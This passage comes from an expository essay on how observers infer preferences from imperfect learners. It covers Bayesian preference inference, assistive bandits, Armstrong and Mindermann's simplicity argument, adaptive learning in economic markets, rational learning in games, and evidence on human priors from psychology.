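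Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, addressed this by inferring beliefs and preferences together. In their model, a person chooses by softmax, the rule that best described the slot-machine players in the brain scanner. The probability that she takes action a is proportional to

exp(α · EU(a))

where EU(a) is the expected utility of the action by her own beliefs, which may be false. The number α measures how reliably she picks the best option. The observer starts with a prior over her utilities, beliefs and other traits, and updates it on her choices by Bayes' rule.

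The model also allows for temptation. People often discount a reward that is d days away by a factor such as 1/(1 + d), so they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such a person may set off for a vegetarian café but go into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who foresees this will take a longer route to avoid the shop.

In one example, a person takes the longer route to the café and passes a closed noodle shop on the way. She may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If the observer thinks she expected it to be open, her route is evidence that she likes noodles, even though she never ate any. An observer who assumed she knew about the closure would miss this explanation.

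Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and had chosen the vegetarian café before. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the most plausible explanation. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker knew. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three explanations highest for each walk. So people do take a person's possible ignorance into account when judging what she wants.

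The third experiment is weaker. The walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, yet 54 per cent of 50 people thought she preferred the café. The model gave this a probability of 59 per cent. The margin of error on the human figure was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The walker was fictional, so Evans and colleagues had no independent facts about what she wanted. Their experiments test whether the model agrees with human judges, who could share its mistakes.

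### People who are still finding out what they like

The person looking for noodles knew that she liked them, but people often don't know how much they will like something until they try it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes. In each round she asks for one of several levers, the robot pulls either that lever or another, and she gets the reward. The robot never sees the rewards, so it can learn what she likes only from her requests.

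If the person already knows which lever is best and asks for it most often, the robot can always pull the lever she has requested most, which also filters out her occasional slips. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot following this rule can fail forever if she is still learning which lever is best.

Suppose she knows that one lever pays 50p and has never tried another, which would pay 60p on average. She asks for whichever lever has paid more on average so far. The second lever pays nothing on its first pull, so she goes back to the first. Once she and the robot have both chosen the familiar lever in the same round, neither ever switches, because she gets no new evidence and the robot takes her requests as proof of what she likes. This is the hot stove effect with an observer who reads her avoidance as a preference. She would have got stuck on her own too, but a robot that allowed for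 learning could have helped by occasionally pulling the unfamiliar lever.

Chan and colleagues simulated people playing 50 rounds with four levers to measure the harm from assuming that people are fully informed. They first had an observer watch five choices and estimate each lever's reward. For three of the five learning rules they tried, an observer who made this assumption estimated the rewards less accurately than if he had watched no choices.

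They then trained robots to help. The table gives the change in the average number of rewards over 50 rounds, compared with what the simulated person would have earned alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot built for that way of learning | Robot built for an informed person |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with one choice in ten at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
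| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Bonus for uncertain levers, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The Gittins index is the optimal rule for an endless game in which later rewards count for less. Someone who follows it hardly needs help, and the robot slightly reduced her reward because its training was imperfect. In four of the five cases, a robot that assumed the person was informed did more harm than good.

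Win-stay, lose-shift benefits most from a robot's help, although it is a poor rule for playing alone. A person following it asks for the same lever again only if it just paid, so a robot that knows her rule can work out every reward from her requests. The rule was the best fit for roughly half of the Amsterdam players, so an informed observer may be able to learn more from real people's choices than their low earnings suggest.

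The robot has to know how she learns as well as that she is learning. When Chan and colleagues paired a win-stay, lose-shift player with a robot built for a player who follows the Gittins index, she lost 2.21 rewards, slightly more than with the robot that assumed she was informed. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the set-up to risk-averse learners, which makes the observer's problem harder still. In the example with the 50p button, a person who dislikes risk and a person who had one bad press may make exactly the same choices from then on.

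Chan simulated all of the people with computer programs that followed simple rules. In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan stood by the central idea but worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and wrote that applying it to real human data would have made the paper much stronger. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people explore in different ways and may do better with an agent that matches their own strategy. If so, no single model of a learner will fit everyone.

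### Separating goals from reasoning

Each of these methods needs an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred preferences become wrong. They also note that several sets of preferences usually fit the same behaviour even when the assumption is right.

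We might hope to do without an assumption by collecting enough behaviour and looking for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't work. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns what she wants into a policy. (Their planner includes all her biases and false beliefs, so it is not an informed planner.) An observer sees at most her policy π, and any pair that satisfies

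p(R) = π

fits everything she does or would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching her for longer would not help.

Many absurd pairs pass this test. Suppose the printer wants money and slows down after a jam because she thinks the press may be worn. Her policy is equally compatible with these descriptions:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this policy whatever she wants.
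- She wants only to perform the very actions she performs, and she chooses perfectly.
- She hates each of those actions and always picks what she hates most.
- She wants to lose money, and her reasoning is exactly backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that favoring simpler descriptions doesn't rule these out. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A short extra piece of code can run the simplest pair that fits the printer to get her policy, then wrap that policy in a planner that ignores rewards. This produces the first absurd description, which is longer than the simplest pair by at most the length of the extra code. Similar code produces the second and third. To get the fourth from the sensible description, a program only has to reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back.

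The proof requires a programming language that can express these operations briefly. A contrived language could give a different result, as with AIXI's prior, but the operations are so basic that most ordinary languages can do this.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their support for this is informal. A sensible description has to specify each of a person's biases and how strong it is, and people disagree about which choices are biased at all. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour without finding one.

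The conjecture matters because the proved part doesn't rule out a simplicity prior favoring the sensible description. The proof shows that some absurd descriptions are almost as simple as the simplest one, but even a small difference in length can greatly change the weight a description gets. If the sensible description were ten bits shorter than its rivals, it would get about a thousand times the weight of each. A defender of Occam's razor can argue that the absurd descriptions should be a little longer because we build them by adding a twist to a sensible one, and scientists routinely reject theories with a pointless twist.

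This defence works only if the shortest program for human behaviour computes that behaviour from goals and reasoning, and it may not. If the shortest program describes neurons and their connections, a description in terms of goals has to be added to it, and the sensible description may need a longer addition than the empty one. The reversed description is especially hard to exclude, because changing two signs turns the sensible description into the reversed one or back again, and the proof doesn't establish which is shorter. Simplicity might still favour the right description, but nobody has shown that it does.

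Another objection is that the argument would also count against physics. Physicists split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they still make progress, even though they could in principle put all the detail into the starting conditions and leave the laws almost empty. But physicists can test a proposed law by setting up new starting conditions, while nobody can give the printer new wants and keep her reasoning fixed. It is also possible that the world has simple laws, and much less likely that a brain contains a neat list of wants.

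All the descriptions of the printer predict the same choices, so a model that only has to predict her speed can use any of them. The differences between them matter for explaining or criticising her choices, because both depend on what she was trying to do. They also matter to anyone who acts for her, since a robot that accepted the reversed description would try to lose her money.

People make such judgements about each other every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how well they reason. They call these "normative assumptions" and hold that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone. They expect that a few modest ones might be enough to infer the rest from data.

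Ignorance may be the easiest case, because an observer can remove it. If he shows the printer a certificate that her press is sound and she speeds up, the natural conclusion is that she ran it slowly because she worried about jams, not because she liked running it slowly. This is still not proof by Armstrong and Mindermann's standard, since her complete policy already included what she would do on seeing a certificate, and the absurd descriptions fit that part of the policy too. The observer has to assume that the certificate changed what she believed and not what she wanted. But that is far easier to accept than the assumption that she knew the condition of the press all along.

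## Whether learning ends in perfect knowledge

Lucas defended the perfectly informed planner as a learner who has finished learning. Whether learning ends in perfect knowledge depends on what people are learning about. A printing press works the same way whatever the printer believes about it, but prices and rivals' behavior can change as people learn about them.

### Learning about a press

Suppose the foreman makes the printer run every job fast. As before, she starts by giving equal weights to a sound press, which jams on 5 per cent of fast runs, and a worn one, which jams on 25 per cent. The press is sound, and it jams twice in 40 runs. Bayes' rule raises the weight of "sound" to 99.7 per cent, so she puts the chance of a jam on the next run at about 5.1 per cent, compared with an informed planner's 5 per cent.

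David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this kind of convergence is very general. It is enough for the learner's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive weight, however small, to the environment she actually faces. With probability one, her forecasts of the whole future then approach the true probabilities. (Solomonoff's error bound is a more exact result for one kind of prior.)

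If her prior beliefs lack a grain of truth, she can become certain of something false. If the press jammed on 12 per cent of fast runs, neither of her hypotheses would be true. But a long record of jams at that rate fits 5 per cent better than 25 per cent, so she would become more and more sure that the press was sound and keep forecasting a 5 per cent jam rate.

Even with a grain of truth, she learns only about what she keeps observing. If she could choose her speed and slowed down permanently after one early jam, no later run would change her weights, because neither kind of press jams at low speed.

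Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, state the guarantee for agents like AIXI. If the agent follows a policy π and its prior gives the true environment μ positive weight, then

V(μ, π, h) − V(ξ, π, h) → 0

as the history h grows. The first term is what the agent would really earn by continuing with π, and the second is what its mixture ξ predicts. The guarantee doesn't extend to policies the agent doesn't follow.

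This supports Lucas's defence for the speeds an experienced printer still uses, but not for one she gave up in her first week.

### Learning about a price

In a market like Muth's, growers who expect a high price plant more and so bring the price down. Suppose that in one such market

price = 10 − 1.5 × expected price

with prices in pounds. An informed planner expects £4, the only forecast that comes true when everyone makes it. But suppose everyone expects £5 in the first season. After that, they might expect the last price to repeat, or they might expect the average of all the prices so far.

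| Season | Forecast, if people expect the last price | Resulting price | Forecast, if people expect the average | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 0.63 | 4.38 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 9.06 | 4.06 | 3.91 |

The growers who copy the last price get further from £4 every season. In the fifth, they would all expect £9.06 and plant so much that the equation gives a price below zero. The growers who use the average are within 10p of £4 by the fourth season and keep getting closer.

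When everyone's forecast is £1 too high, the price is £1.50 too low, so growers who use that price as their next forecast make a bigger error in the other direction. Averaging moves the forecast only part of the way towards each new price: half of the way for the second price, a third for the third and a quarter for the fourth. The overshooting therefore dies out, and growers who react less to the latest price learn more.

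Averaging fails if high expectations push the price up strongly enough. Suppose people buy an asset because they expect a high price, and the price is −2 + 1.5 × expected price. The equilibrium is again £4. If people first expect £5, the price is £5.50. If they then expect the average of past prices, the next two prices are £6.25 and £6.81. Each new price is above the average of the earlier ones, so forecasts keep rising and never return to £4.

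### Agents who behave like econometricians

Sargent complained that people in rational expectations models know more than the economists who study them. He proposed modelling people who instead estimate the economy's behaviour from past data, as an econometrician would. George Evans (2019), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, defends this approach with what he calls the cognitive consistency principle, that people in a model should be about as smart as economists.

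In *Adaptation in Artificial Economies*, a chapter of his book that QuantEcon publishes online, Sargent starts with a market that Margaret Bray studied in 1982. The price is a + b × expected price, plus a random shock, and people forecast it by averaging past prices. Bray showed that if b is less than one, their forecasts converge to the rational expectations equilibrium with probability one. If b is greater than one, the forecasts don't converge at all. The value of b is −1.5 in the crop market and 1.5 in the asset market.

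Convergence can be very slow. Sargent simulates a market in which a is 5, b is 0.7 and people first expect a price of 8, although the equilibrium is about 16.7. Their forecasts are too low on average at first, and the error shrinks over time. Without the shocks, people who have seen 50 prices still expect about 2 less than the equilibrium price, and that error doesn't halve until they have seen about 500. The theorem implies that learning ends in perfect knowledge here, but if people saw one price a year, an economist who modeled them as perfectly informed planners would be wrong about them for centuries.

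Real forecasters can use more than past prices. *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification* (Bray and Savin, 1986) studies people who observe something else that affects the price, as growers might observe the weather, and who estimate its effect from past data by ordinary regression or Bayesian methods. According to Evans's summary of this work and a 1989 paper by Albert Marcet and Sargent, the same condition applies here, and regression forecasts reach the equilibrium with probability one if b is below one and with probability zero if b is above one.

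Evans and Seppo Honkapohja developed a test that works for many other models, called expectational stability. It uses Sargent's distinction between the perceived law of motion, which people believe, and the actual one that their belief produces. If growers believe that the crop's price averages a, the price they bring about averages T(a) = 10 − 1.5a. The test imagines the belief moving gradually towards the result:

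da/dτ = T(a) − a = 10 − 2.5a

Here τ is an artificial measure of time. The right-hand side is negative when a is above 4 and positive when it is below, so the belief moves towards 4 from either side and the equilibrium is stable. For the asset, the right-hand side is −2 + 0.5a, which pushes the belief further from 4. When people have several quantities to estimate, the test requires every eigenvalue of T's matrix of derivatives to have a real part less than one. The crop market passes the test even though its price moves further and further from equilibrium when people copy the last price. This is because the test assumes that beliefs change in small steps, while copying moves the belief all the way to the last price.

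Learning can also help predict which equilibrium will occur when a model has several, a question that rational expectations leaves open. Evans (2021), in *Theories of Learning and Economic Policy*, notes that often only some of the equilibria are stable under learning. However, more than one may be stable, and a stable equilibrium may not be a good one. In some models, people can learn to react to an irrelevant signal, such as sunspots, and their shared reaction makes the signal matter.

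The planner and learner models can also support opposite policies. Some economists have argued that a central bank can raise inflation from 1 to 3 per cent by announcing the new target and fixing its interest rate at 4 per cent instead of 2. In a model with rational expectations, 3 per cent inflation is an equilibrium under that policy. Evans describes a simulation, from his work with Bruce McGough, in which people almost believe the announcement and expect 2.8 per cent. The real cost of borrowing is then 1.2 per cent instead of 1, so people spend a little less and inflation falls short of the forecast. They lower their forecasts, which raises the real cost of borrowing further, and the economy enters a deepening recession. The simulation is not evidence about a real central bank, but it shows that an equilibrium can exist even when people cannot reach it by learning.

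### Why the learners' forecasts are wrong on the way

People who learn this way keep making an avoidable mistake. In the second season of the crop market, everyone who averages expects £2.50, but an observer who knew how they forecast would predict £6.25. Bray and Savin point out that the regression would suit an outsider observing a settled market, but people inside an unsettled one overlook how their own learning affects the price. Norman (2012), in *Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium*, quotes Sargent's description of such people as aiming at "moving targets".

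Letting everyone use the observer's forecast doesn't repair the mistake. If everyone expects £6.25, the price is £0.63, and if everyone corrects for that too, it is £9.06. Copying the last price produced the same numbers, but now they come from people reasoning within a single season. Each grower can solve the equation and get £4, but that forecast is right only if the others expect £4 too, which the equation doesn't guarantee.

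In calmer markets, people can reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone. Suppose the price is 6 − 0.5 × expected price, which also has an equilibrium at £4. Nobody will expect a negative price, so the price can't exceed £6. Everyone can work this out, so nobody expects more than £6 and the price can't be below £3. It then can't exceed £4.50 or be below £3.75, and further steps close in on £4 before anyone plants. In the original market, the same argument first shows that the price can't exceed £10, but the next step gives a lower limit of minus £5, which rules out nothing new. Evans describes how Roger Guesnerie studied this kind of reasoning and found that even "hyper-rational" people who know the whole model may be unable to coordinate on its equilibrium.

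So growers in the original market can reach the planner's forecast by averaging a few seasons of prices, but not by reasoning about each other. This supports Lucas's view that such knowledge comes from experience. It also means that economists can't use people's cleverness to justify assuming that they have this knowledge.

### The rules people use

Experiments can test whether people average past prices. Evans reports that Cars Hommes and his co-authors found that laboratory subjects often use one of several simple rules. Some expect the last price to repeat, some expect trends to continue, and some have adaptive expectations, moving their forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest price. The mix of rules changes over time.

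In the crop market, whether growers learned the equilibrium would depend on how many used each forecasting rule. Suppose some growers copy the last price and the rest have settled on £4. If 60 per cent copy, the price's distance from £4 shrinks by a tenth each season, but if 80 per cent copy, it grows by a fifth. The dividing line is two-thirds. Growers who expect trends to continue destabilise the price more than copiers do. Having seen £2.50 and then £6.25, a grower who expects the same rise again forecasts £10, and if everyone did, the equation would give a price of minus £5. An experiment in which forecasts converge may therefore show only that enough people used a steady rule in a market where prices didn't react too strongly to forecasts.

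With adaptive expectations, the crop price gets close to £4 if people move their forecasts less than 80 per cent of the way towards each new price. With random shocks, the forecasts never settle completely, because people keep adjusting them by the same fraction. If that fraction is a quarter, the variance of the price stays about 16 per cent higher than it would be if everyone always expected £4.

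This may be sensible, like the bandit players' forgetting, even though it looks like a failure to learn. Evans points out that giving old data less weight is especially plausible for people who worry that the economy's structure might change. They have to keep reacting to news, so they never reach a planner's fixed probabilities, even if the economy stays the same.

### Correct forecasts and false beliefs

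Learning can also settle on beliefs that are not fully correct. If the growers' forecasting rule leaves out something that matters, such as last year's rain, regression can at best find the most accurate rule among those that omit it. Economists call the result a restricted perceptions equilibrium. Moll's households, who forecast interest rates from prices and ignore the distribution of wealth, could end up in one.

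A subtler case is the self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone forecasts common events correctly but may be wrong about rare ones. Norman adapts Sargent's example of a government that wants low unemployment and low inflation, and tries to minimise the sum of their squares. Suppose unemployment averages 5 per cent at any steady rate of inflation, and only unexpected inflation lowers it, by one point for each point. The government wrongly believes that expected inflation lowers unemployment too.

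Suppose the government aims for 5 per cent inflation every year. People come to expect that, so unemployment is also 5 per cent. The government concludes that unemployment equals 10 minus inflation, and if that were true, 5 per cent of each would be the best it could do. Inflation misses the target slightly each year, and since nobody expected the misses, unemployment moves just as the government predicts, so all its evidence supports its theory. If it aimed for zero inflation and persisted, it would find that unemployment still averaged 5 per cent, but it expects 10 and never tries, like the printer who stopped running her press fast.

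Norman proposes learners who can escape. Each holds a hypothesis about the economy, acts on it with occasional random mistakes, and tests it from time to time against new data. If the hypothesis fails, the learner picks another at random. The mistakes supply evidence that the government in the example never gets. Norman proves that if the tests use enough data and everyone has a reason to predict well, the learners spend almost all their time close to a rational expectations equilibrium. But they can't stay there permanently, because even a true hypothesis sometimes fails a test by chance.

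"Almost all their time" describes the very long run, and learners who pick hypotheses at random are slow to find a good one. If one hypothesis in a thousand were close enough to the truth and each test took fifty observations, a single learner would need at least 50,000 observations on average to find such a hypothesis. People presumably choose hypotheses more cleverly, but Norman's proof does not cover how they do so.

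### Learning about a rival

Suppose two print shops on opposite sides of a street each set either high or low prices every week. If both charge high prices, each earns £300, and if both charge low prices, each earns £100. If only one charges low prices, it takes all the customers and earns £400 while the other earns nothing. Each owner has to forecast what the other will do while the other does the same.

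Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied games like this that go on forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the other players' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always chooses the best policy for her beliefs. In the two-player version, which was published first, each player's beliefs must give some positive probability to the strategy the other really uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players then eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium, or something very close to one. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so each behaves like an informed planner who knows what the rest will do.

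Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein describe a case where the condition holds. Suppose each owner believes that her rival has either picked a week to start undercutting or decided never to start, and will charge low prices for ever if undercut before then. An owner who is sure that her rival will start in week 10 does best to start in week 9. The rival considers that strategy possible, along with every other best reply, so both owners have a grain of truth. They end up charging either high prices for ever or low prices from some week on. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the owners' priors determine which one they reach. The difference between the two is worth £200 a week to each owner.

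The list is small, and adding strategies to it can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the owners also consider "tit for tat", which starts with high prices and then copies whatever the rival did the week before. The best reply to some beliefs is then a strategy that isn't on the list. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about. AIXI has the same problem, because its list contains every computable environment but AIXI itself isn't computable. In general, then, a world that contains a second AIXI is not on the list.

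### Why rational players may be unpredictable

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty runs deep. His result covers games such as matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out his four conditions on the set of strategies that players consider possible:

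- Players learn to predict any strategy in the set.
- The set contains simple variations of each strategy, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy in the set that uses chance, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the first was reasonably likely to take.
- Each player can find a nearly best reply in the set.

Nachbar proved that no set can meet all four conditions. If one did, it would contain Ann's nearly best reply, and therefore also a deterministic version of that reply and the same version with heads and tails swapped. If Ann played the deterministic version and Bob played the swapped one, he would show the opposite of her coin every time. She would lose every round, although the first condition says that she would learn to predict him.

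Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found a related problem when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose matching on tails is worth £1 to Ann and matching on heads is worth £1.003, but Bob doesn't know this. She is willing to choose at random only if she thinks Bob will show heads with probability exactly 1/2.003, or about 49.93 per cent. If her estimate differs from this at all, one side of the coin is better and she will always show that side. When small random amounts change both players' payoffs, an exact tie almost never happens, so rational players almost never randomise.

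But if Ann doesn't randomise and Bob learns to predict her, he will beat her every time. She will then have a reason to change how she plays, and his prediction will fail. Foster and Young show that this loop makes the players' predictions substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time. They conclude that in some situations, perfectly rational agents can't learn to predict each other just by watching each other's actions.

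Both results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but they show how hard its condition is to meet. When learning fails for this reason, the cause isn't laziness, a bad memory or too little data, so an observer who saw Bob keep mispredicting Ann could not conclude that he reasoned badly.

### A set of strategies that contains its own best replies

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large set of strategies that avoids the problem. If Ann's strategy is a program that simulates Bob's, and Bob's simulates hers, neither program ever finishes. The researchers instead let every program consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program might use the oracle to check whether another program is more likely to show heads than tails.

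A program could try to make the oracle wrong by asking it whether the program will probably show heads or tails, then showing the opposite. The oracle answers at random, with equal chances, so the program shows heads half the time and tails half the time, and neither answer is false. The set of all strategies that programs can carry out with the oracle's help includes every computable strategy, as well as best replies to beliefs about the set itself. Nachbar's result does not apply to this set because some of its random strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it, which violates his third condition.

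With this set, players can have a grain of truth about each other if they know what game they are in, but otherwise they may still fail because bad priors can stop them exploring, as can happen with AIXI. Leike and colleagues describe Ann repeatedly showing heads, heads, tails while Bob always shows heads. Ann wins two-thirds of the rounds, and Bob could do much better by responding to her pattern. But each has a dogmatic prior that favours the current policy, so neither changes. If both explore by using Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches one in any computable game. Even then, they generally don't learn what the other would do in situations that never arise.

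Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the original three researchers, report that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they supply one. They show that in a known repeated game, purely Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole set come close to a Nash equilibrium without added exploration. They also show that an ordinary program can approximate such strategies as closely as we like, although we can't tell from the program how close it has come.

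Their answer to Foster and Young depends on the oracle. Their setting has too few strategies and payoffs to allow arbitrary tiny changes, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value, so that players are willing to randomise. The answer is good mathematically, but in a real game of pennies nothing adjusts the players' beliefs to produce an exact tie.

All the players must also use the same oracle, because different reflective oracles can give different answers where the definition does not determine one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for people who cooperate at least partly, such as members of a common culture. In that case, the two shop owners' ability to predict each other would come partly from what they shared before the first week of trading.

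## What people know before they learn

Even if the two shop owners came from different cultures, both would expect a cup to fall when they let go of it and could tell an angry customer from a contented one. Before its first observation, AIXI has only a preference for shorter programs, while a person starts with a body, instincts and adults who teach her. AIXI could still be a good model of human learning if people got most of what they know by looking for simple patterns in their experience, but it would be a poor one if people learn quickly mainly because they already know so much.

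### Simplicity as a psychological principle

A child learning to talk hears a limited number of sentences, and infinitely many grammars fit them. The same problem comes up in seeing and reasoning. Chater and Vitányi (2003) argue in *Simplicity* that people solve it by choosing the pattern that gives the shortest description of the data. Chater and Vitányi trace this idea to the physicist Ernst Mach.

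The description has to be complete enough to rebuild the data, so it includes both the pattern and the details the pattern doesn't determine. A grammar that allows any string of words is very short, but specifying which strings the child heard then takes a long message. A grammar that lists every sentence she has heard is as long as the data. A sensible grammar makes the combined length of grammar and message shorter than either of these does. The same trade-off applies in AIXI, because a program has to reproduce the agent's whole history, and the program's weight depends on its length.

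Chater and Vitányi collect evidence from many areas of psychology. People find simple patterns easier to pick out of noise and to remember. The length of the shortest formula for a category, such as "A, and either B or C", closely predicts how fast people learn the category. Much of this evidence also fits the main rival account of perception, in which people choose the most probable interpretation, because the two accounts are mathematically close.

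Chater and Vitányi also point out two obstacles to testing the principle. The length of a description depends on the code the mind uses, and psychologists disagree about what that code is. People might also prefer the simplest pattern but fail to find it.

### Compressing sounds and inferring rules

*A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) dealt with the first obstacle by proposing a specific code. The code has two basic instructions, stay on the same tone or switch to the other, and it can repeat any instruction or group of instructions. Sixteen alternating tones have a short description in this code, as do eight high tones followed by eight low ones. People heard a sequence of sixteen tones repeatedly and tried to notice when a tone was wrong. The longer the sequence's shortest description, the worse they did, with a correlation of 0.98 across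 ten sequences. At the highest level of complexity, they caught only 41 per cent of the wrong tones.

The correlation fell to 0.63 for twelve tones. With six tones, description length made no measurable difference once Planton and colleagues allowed for how often one tone followed another. They had expected a weaker effect, since people can remember six tones without compressing them. This suggests that people compress sequences to save memory. AIXI's preference for short programs is instead a belief about which environments are likely, and someone could store tunes in compressed form without expecting the world to be simple.

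In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024), about 390 people saw a list of numbers, typed what they thought a hidden rule would turn it into, and then saw the right answer. One rule turned 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7, and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. Another rule gave the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, and about half never learned it. Across 100 rules, people were right 52 per cent of the time on average, although a random guess would almost never be right. Those with no programming experience did nearly as well as experienced programmers.

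This is closer to what AIXI does, because people seemed to find short programs that reproduced the data and then used them to predict. But they did so quickly, typically answering in about 15 seconds. Fleet, a model that searches for programs by making small random changes, matched people when it had 500,000 steps for each example but did much worse with 5,000. Rule and colleagues' model stayed within the range of human performance with only 20 steps. They had given it tools for revising programs, such as storing all the examples and then looking for the structure they share. The model did badly on rules that didn't suit these tools, including reversing a list, which people usually got right. Both models could express the same programs, so the difference in speed came from the tools they started with.

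### A general learner or a set of modules

The anatomy of the brain might show how much people start with. According to evolved modularity, a view associated with the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, evolution built much of the brain's machinery for particular tasks, and learning mainly adjusts it. On the opposite view, the brain is a universal learning machine that starts with a method of learning, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and gets the rest from experience.

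The best evidence for a general learner comes from brains that receive unusual inputs. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) that normally handles hearing. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Thaler and colleagues found in 2011 that blind people who navigate by echoes process the echoes largely in regions that normally handle sight. Supporters of the general learner also argue that the genome is far too small to specify the brain's trillions of connections one by one. They conclude that one good learning method would have evolved more easily than many separate skills.

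But the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and often in other species too. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces. Many such people never fully recover, although a general learner should be able to train another region to take over. The rewired ferrets also saw less well than normal ones. Supporters of the general learner reply that a region may become visual just because the nerves from the eyes end there, that the surgery was crude, and that many people do relearn skills after a stroke.

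The rewiring is strong evidence that evolution doesn't commit each patch of cortex to one sense, but much weaker evidence that people learn as AIXI does, because sights and sounds both come from a world of lasting objects that mostly move smoothly. A learning method that assumed such a world could work with either sense and still fail in most of the environments on AIXI's list. Even if people are general learners, the brain's initial layout acts as a prior.

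### A game without its familiar appearance

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much adults depend on what they already know. They had people play a game without telling them that they had to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, and take a key to a door. They then changed how the game looked without changing how it worked, and a different group of 120 people played each version.

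| What players saw | Average time (minutes) | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with patterns like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
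| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| No cues to objects, their meaning, where to walk or climb, or what was alike | 20 | 40 |

Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay because so many people gave up on the last version, and its average time of 20 minutes may understate how hard it was. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

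If AIXI played this game with no earlier experience, a picture of a key would not lead it to look for a door. It might find the plain blocks easier, because a shorter program can draw them. Dubey and colleagues tried a learning algorithm without human knowledge on a smaller version of the game. The algorithm did about as well with plain blocks, decoys or disguised platforms as with the original pictures, so visual clutter probably doesn't explain why people struggled. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to an assumption about visual similarity built into its neural network.

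However, the players were adults who had already learned that keys open doors. An AIXI that had lived among people for thirty years would probably fetch the key first too, so the fair comparison is between an AIXI with no experience and a newborn baby.

According to the developmental research that Dubey and colleagues review, babies expect an object to move as a connected whole at two months, and start to group things by similarity at three to five months. They can't quickly recognise individual objects, or tell a step they can walk down from a cliff, until they are about a year and a half old or more. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the knowledge babies acquire earliest is also the most important in the game. Their results support this only weakly. The version with decoys also hid what the objects were, and the one with mismatched platforms also hid where players could walk. If we subtract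 those effects, removing each kind of cue slowed players by between 2.5 and 3.4 minutes, too narrow a range for a firm ranking.

A two-month-old infant has been awake for hundreds of hours, so she may have learned what to expect of objects. Other mammals provide clearer evidence of inborn knowledge. A foal can stand and follow its mother within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how from a prior as general as AIXI's.

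### Artificial learners with human-like theories

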